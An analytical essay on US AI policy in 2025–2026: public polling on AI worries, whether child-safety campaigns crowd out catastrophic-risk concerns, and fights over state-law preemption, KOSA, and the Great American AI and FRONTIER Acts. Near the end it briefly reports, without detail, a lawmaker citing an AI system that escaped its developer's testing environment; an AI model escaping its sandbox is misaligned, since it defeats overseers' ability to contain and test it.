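The largest survey that bears on the dispute is *On the Razor's Edge* (July 2025), from the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to take up AI as a cause. It surveyed more than 10,000 people, who lived in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, according to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*. Transformer reported that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. The top concern, shared by about 60 percent, was that AI would replace human relationships. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their child might form a romantic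 relationship with an AI.

McCoy's side can take this result to mean that advocates worried about extinction need allies to get any attention, while Leicht's side can take it to mean that those allies would drop extinction first. The ranking can't settle the disagreement, because it compares concerns at one moment and doesn't show whether one leads to another. People who rank extinction last may also still worry about it.

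When Seismic asked where AI would do the most good, people put biosecurity and pandemic prevention first. Much of the public expects AI to prevent a pandemic, while AI safety advocates fear that it will help someone cause one. People can believe both, but a parent who comes to distrust chatbots has no obvious reason to start thinking about pathogens, so voters may not connect chatbot harms to catastrophic risk on their own.

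Some campaigners also cite a Seismic finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years. The Raines' lawsuit can't have crowded out that concern, because Seismic published its survey a month before they sued. A difference in wording or sampling between the earlier and later polls might explain the fall.

Some evidence suggests that the concerns go together. In a survey of the US public, people who supported the "AI ethics" position, which emphasizes present harms, were also more likely to agree that AI poses significant danger. The researchers suspected that their questions were measuring a general tendency to worry about AI. If so, ordinary people don't divide into the camps that advocates do. But such a tendency could produce this result even if a campaign about one danger wouldn't make people worry about the other.

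### Does attention to one risk reduce attention to another?

The most thorough attempt to measure crowding out concerned the opposite direction. In late 2023, a writer on the EA Forum who worked in AI governance used five kinds of evidence to check that year's complaint that talk of extinction distracted from present harms.

The first was policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers, and members of Congress kept introducing bills on present harms. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit, three of the four roundtables on risks concerned subjects related to extinction.

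The writer then examined Google searches and found that interest in researchers and organizations that focus on present harms had mostly held steady or grown. In a statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright, but with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The writer admitted that the model probably left out other causes.

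Critics of AI's present harms also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge of interest in extinction risk, and their funding held up. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after a grant of $570,000 over five years in 2021. The writer also considered environmentalism, where rich countries have reduced air pollution while worrying about climate change, though they could have done so even if climate change had been a distraction. The writer concluded that attention to extinction risk had probably not taken attention or money from present harms so far, and that people would do better to argue about how large the risks are.

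Attention to children could still draw attention away from catastrophic risk. Present harms have victims who keep them in the news, and the groups that work on them already had funders like Ford when extinction became news. Catastrophic risk has no such victims, and in the writer's data, searches about extinction fell back after the spring of 2023 without any child-safety campaign to displace them. Attention to AI was also growing in 2023, so every concern could gain at once, whereas legislators negotiating a single bill often have to give something up.

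An experiment by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, has the same limitation. Stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, but points out that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. AI safety advocates are afraid of losing those, and few of them think that a voter who hears about Adam Raine will become less afraid of extinction.

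### Which messages make people act?

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, set out to test people's willingness to act on AI risk, which is different from their worry about it. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described experiments in both the United States and Britain, or in only one of them if the group raised less money. The group's March 2026 trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act.

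The message about human extinction scored lowest, at 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to relationships 38. The scores are relative, not percentages of readers willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The result supports Sherman's view that warning about extinction is a poor way to recruit the public. It offers less support for using companion chatbots instead, because the message about harm to relationships also did badly. The trial did not test a message about children and companion chatbots, which might have done much better. Anger about child safety did rise in participants' written answers during the week when sexualized images made by xAI's chatbot Grok were widely covered in the news. This suggests that people respond strongly to harm to children while it is in the news, but it is weaker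 evidence than a randomized comparison. We also can't tell from a signature on a general petition whether the signer would support rules against catastrophic risk.

A message that fails with the public can still work on politicians. A three-person team at ControlAI, a British campaign group, talked to members of Parliament about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to publicly support AI safety measures. Advocates could reasonably use one message with politicians and another with the public.

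No published study appears to have tested the central claim in this dispute. To test it, a researcher would have to tell some people about a case like Raine, tell others nothing, and then ask both groups about laws on catastrophic risk. Another useful experiment would test whether people lose interest in such laws after hearing that their state has already protected children from chatbots, as Leicht's argument against narrow rules predicts. Participants in the existing experiments were also ordinary adults, while much of the fear about diversion concerns a few hundred legislators and their staff.

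## Has alliance with child-safety groups helped or hindered frontier regulation?

Since the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times to preempt state AI laws, and AI safety advocates and child-safety groups have mostly opposed these attempts together. Congress has not passed a broad preemption law. But it has not passed a law on frontier models either, and advocates disagree about whether the alliance is partly to blame for that.

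### The 2025 moratorium

The moratorium was part of a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. On the last Sunday in June, Senator Ted Cruz, who was leading the push for the moratorium, agreed on a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican and a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). KOSA would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. The compromise cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of artists' voices and likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico, reported that Blackburn agreed partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance KOSA.

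The deal lasted about a day. That night LawAI, a law and AI research group, produced an analysis showing that the carve-out might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The carve-out covered a state law only if the law placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and companies could have argued in court that many child-safety rules did. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) that the new language "fixes nothing". Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, two populist allies of President Trump, reportedly called Blackburn's office as well. On Monday night she abandoned the deal and backed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz saw that he had lost and endorsed the amendment too, and it passed 99 to 1.

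Transformer gave AI safety groups much of the credit. Without LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Blackburn might have kept to the compromise. But she had been ready to settle when she believed it exempted protections for children and artists, and she changed her mind only when she learned that it might not. Transformer therefore called the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety, and said that a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks, like SB 1047, would probably have passed.

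The bet is hard to test because nobody offered the Senate that narrower moratorium. Blackburn's behavior supports it, but she was one senator, and the Republican governors who also opposed the moratorium may have cared more about their states' authority than about child safety or catastrophic risk. Both sides of the later argument could still cite the episode, since the alliance had saved the states' power to regulate frontier developers, but the states might have lost that power if the carve-out had been better drafted.

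### Should advocates have traded preemption for a frontier law?

In October 2025 Dean Ball published a draft law in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. It would have required frontier developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce serious risks. Developers of widely used language models would also have had to publish a specification of how they intend their models to behave, with an annex on any changes they make for children. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enacting laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. Lawsuits like Raine could have continued, because Ball left general state law alone. But a new state law requiring chatbots to have suicide-prevention protocols might well have counted as a mental health law.

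Ball mainly wanted to stop states from regulating too early. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, supported a similar trade for a different reason. He thought that AI safety advocates were about to lose their influence and that their allies would displace them.

Leicht argued that voters were starting to care about AI's effects on jobs and children, and he saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become as prominent. Child-safety groups and labor unions had readily opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked the laws each of them favored. They had much less reason to support a particular law on catastrophic risk when they could ask for one that dealt only with their own concern. Negotiators cut clauses without strong backing when a bill is close to passing, and Leicht doubted that child-safety groups would risk their own bill to save a clause added for AI safety advocates.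 California legislators had just removed independent audits from two child-safety bills, which fits his account.

Leicht also worried about Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had launched with $100 million. He thought it would struggle to defeat popular child-safety rules but could easily get the frontier provisions attached to them removed. Child-safety groups might then start leaving AI safety advocates out of meetings to avoid attracting the super PAC's attention.

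Leicht expected the industry's position to weaken too as the public turned against AI, so he thought both sides should settle before the 2026 midterm elections. AI safety advocates would accept fairly broad preemption in return for a federal law stronger than SB 53, with at least some light testing before release. He wanted them to negotiate quietly, and suggested groups with close allies could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while signaling to Congress that they would not fight the deal.

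Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, called this "a terrible idea" in *A deal not worth making*. He thought the deal could not pass. Supporters of the moratorium had failed to find even 50 votes in the Senate, and outside a budget bill they would probably need 60. Everyone expected a carve-out for child safety, but Democrats would demand more carve-outs, and each would lose Republican votes. He also thought Leicht overestimated the super PACs. They were modeled on the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and there was little evidence that it had swung elections.

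Hashim also objected that if AI safety advocates abandoned their partners, they would confirm their critics' view of them as conniving and too close to industry, and would find it harder to build coalitions later. He agreed with Leicht that other concerns would get far more attention than frontier safety, but thought this made allies even more necessary. He recommended federal rules on transparency, perhaps with testing, and legal authority for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that evaluates AI models. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws only on those subjects.

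Leicht's advice is hard to reconcile with his own case against narrow child-safety rules, apparently published only about a week earlier. There he called the public's alarm about chatbots a "promising policy window" and wanted advocates to use it for broader policy. In the later essay, he told advocates to make a deal quickly, before the same alarm sidelined them, and to keep provisions on present harms out of the bill.

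In both essays, Leicht expected narrow child-safety rules to do little about larger problems and thought that AI politics would soon harden. The broader policy he had in mind in the earlier essay mostly concerned how persuasive chatbots treat their users, so he could consistently want a public debate about that and a private deal about catastrophic risk. But a deal that preempted state laws on chatbots and mental health would have narrowed the debate he had just asked for, and he did not explain how advocates could pursue both.

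### What the White House offered

Congress did not take up either proposal. In November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That effort also failed, and in December President Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and directed officials to recommend a federal law preempting them. The recommended law was not to preempt lawful state protections for children, but the order put no such limit on the task force's lawsuits. Two months later the White House opposed Utah's HB 286, which covered both children and catastrophic risk.

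In March 2026, the White House published a four-page legislative framework with child safety as its first subject. It called for age checks and for features to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm among minors, but asked Congress to avoid rules that might lead to "excessive litigation". It also asked Congress to preempt state AI laws and not to create a new AI regulator. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* noted that the framework omitted biological risk, loss of control and reporting by frontier developers, and argued that the administration had designed it to split the coalition. MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws* quoted ARI's president, Brad Carson, calling the framework "Mad Max for the AI industry".

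Two days earlier, Blackburn had released a draft bill that included reporting requirements for frontier developers. This is some of the best evidence that the alliance has helped, because in 2025 she had nearly settled for a child-safety carve-out. But she may have decided on the requirements independently of the alliance, and after the White House published its framework she said she looked forward to helping "codify the President's agenda".

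In June the administration was negotiating an explicit trade with Congress, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The deal would block state AI laws in exchange for KOSA, federal age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorized digital copies of their voice and likeness. None of these would regulate the development of frontier models. Leicht had wanted AI safety advocates to trade away their opposition to preemption while it still gave them leverage. The White House was instead offering concessions to supporters of child safety and artists' rights to end their opposition, as critics of the alliance had feared.

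The trade does not appear to have gone through. On June 29 the House passed a package of children's online safety bills by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Senator Richard Blumenthal had already called the House's version of KOSA "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*). On August 5 a Senate committee advanced its own version (Campbell, 2026, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that the committee advanced four bills in all, dealing with addictive design and AI chatbots, and that several senators thought the House package "toothless". Neither chamber's version appears to have become law by early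 December.

This is only limited reassurance for AI safety advocates, because the House and Senate were arguing about how strict the rules for platforms should be, and a compromise on that could have revived the trade. We don't know whether child-safety groups would have turned down a strong KOSA to protect state laws on catastrophic risk.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for feedback (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Unlike the White House's offer, the draft gave AI safety advocates much of what they wanted and child-safety groups almost nothing.

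In *Congress Should Do Something*, a LawAI commentary, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as SB 53 does. Auditors licensed by CAISI would have regularly checked whether developers' precautions were adequate, and CAISI would have received $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules. In return, the draft would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

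Bullock thought courts would probably read that phrase broadly. The draft exempted state laws on what happens after a model's release, but judges tend to look at what a law does in practice. Idaho's law on chatbots and children, for example, applies to the companies that operate chatbots. If a company could comply only by changing how it trains its model, a court might decide the law regulates development and strike it down.

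ARI campaigned against the draft. Carson said it would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling, according to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. ARI, Encode, Public Citizen and others collected thousands of petitions from voters in Trahan's home state, where ARI also ran ads. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* reports that more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against preemption, and that child-safety advocates joined union leaders and civil rights campaigners at an ARI press conference. Leicht's prediction that child-safety groups would start avoiding AI safety advocates had not come true by then.

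In July, Leicht's *The Flood* blamed the alliance for the draft's reception. He conceded that preemption had real costs, but thought the safety gains were unmistakable and that prominent AI safety groups had rejected them without weighing them. He wrote that ARI's ads linked preemption to murders and school shootings, one ending with a candlelight vigil for dead children, but that none discussed the bill's merits for safety. He thought these groups had committed to a coalition that was good at blocking proposals but could not agree to a trade, since most of its members would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI.

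Leicht admitted that he liked the draft and that it was unlikely to pass anyway. He worried more that another legislator who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the coalition about copyright or privacy might see what happened to Trahan and leave AI alone.

ARI's announcement partly supports his view. It listed the state laws at risk, including those protecting children online, and did not mention the audits or CAISI. But advocates could also oppose the draft for reasons unrelated to child safety. Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block the stronger state laws on AI development that he expected between 2027 and 2029. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*,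 2026).

Bullock also disputed the idea that the coalition could never accept a trade. He expected most AI safety advocates, and critics such as child-safety groups, to support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly preempted only the state laws on catastrophic risk that it replaced. Hashim had proposed something similar the previous October.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors soon moved in that direction. On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which took the frontier provisions out of the larger draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) described a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors, credited researchers, experts and "civil society advocates" with improving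 the bill.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) does not appear to have answered Leicht's essay directly, but its response to the new bill is relevant to his charge. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson said he was pleased that the sponsors had addressed some of the critics' concerns. He objected that preemption would start at once, while the new system of auditors would take years to set up. He also objected that preemption would have no end date, whereas in the June draft it would have expired after three years. He disliked leaving developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model, although the bill would let the government halt its deployment. ARI also wanted a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

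Most of these arguments are about frontier safety. Carson did warn that loose drafting might affect state laws protecting patients and consumers. But he did not reject a trade on principle, and we would expect him to have done so if ARI's allies had constrained it. ARI still did not endorse the bill. The campaign may have persuaded the sponsors to narrow the bill, though they had released the June version to collect criticism and might have narrowed it anyway.

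Child-safety politics did little to bring about the bill either. Trahan wrote that she had supported the June draft because of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials that spring. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media had argued in Transformer the previous November that concern for children made safety a subject in AI policy when officials had talked mainly about beating China. That concern may have helped make the bill possible, but the reasons the sponsors gave were dangers from frontier models. Mythos and the escape also count against Leicht's belief in 2025 that frontier safety had no obvious way to gain political attention.

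### Where the bills stood at the end of 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found legislators more willing to regulate but did not expect legislation to pass quickly. The bill does not appear to have passed since, and it will expire if Congress does not enact it before its term ends in early January.

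On paper, AI safety advocates gained by refusing Ball's October 2025 deal, which offered transparency rules. Nine months later, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were offering independent audits and federal enforcement, with preemption aimed mainly at catastrophic risk. Hashim had advised holding out for roughly these terms, though Mythos probably did more than the alliance to improve them. Hashim also thought such a bill could pass, but it has not so far.

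Waiting also had a downside. With no law to rely on, the administration used export controls in June to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thought officials would keep improvising like this until Congress acted. Some AI safety advocates share his impatience. A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI called for a federal law in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026) reports that ARI announced a new branch to lobby in all 50 states on frontier risks and on threats to workers and families.

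The elections have not settled the argument about money either. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent heavily against Alex Bores, whom AI safety donors supported, and Bores lost. But the winner had been the favorite from the start, and Leicht himself wrote that nobody had a compelling story about what the spending achieved.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) suggests this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Leicht had warned advocates not to wait for a new Congress, because he expected AI to be more partisan by then and frontier safety to be a smaller part of the debate. If he was right, Democrats will pass rules on children and jobs and leave out the FRONTIER Act's provisions.
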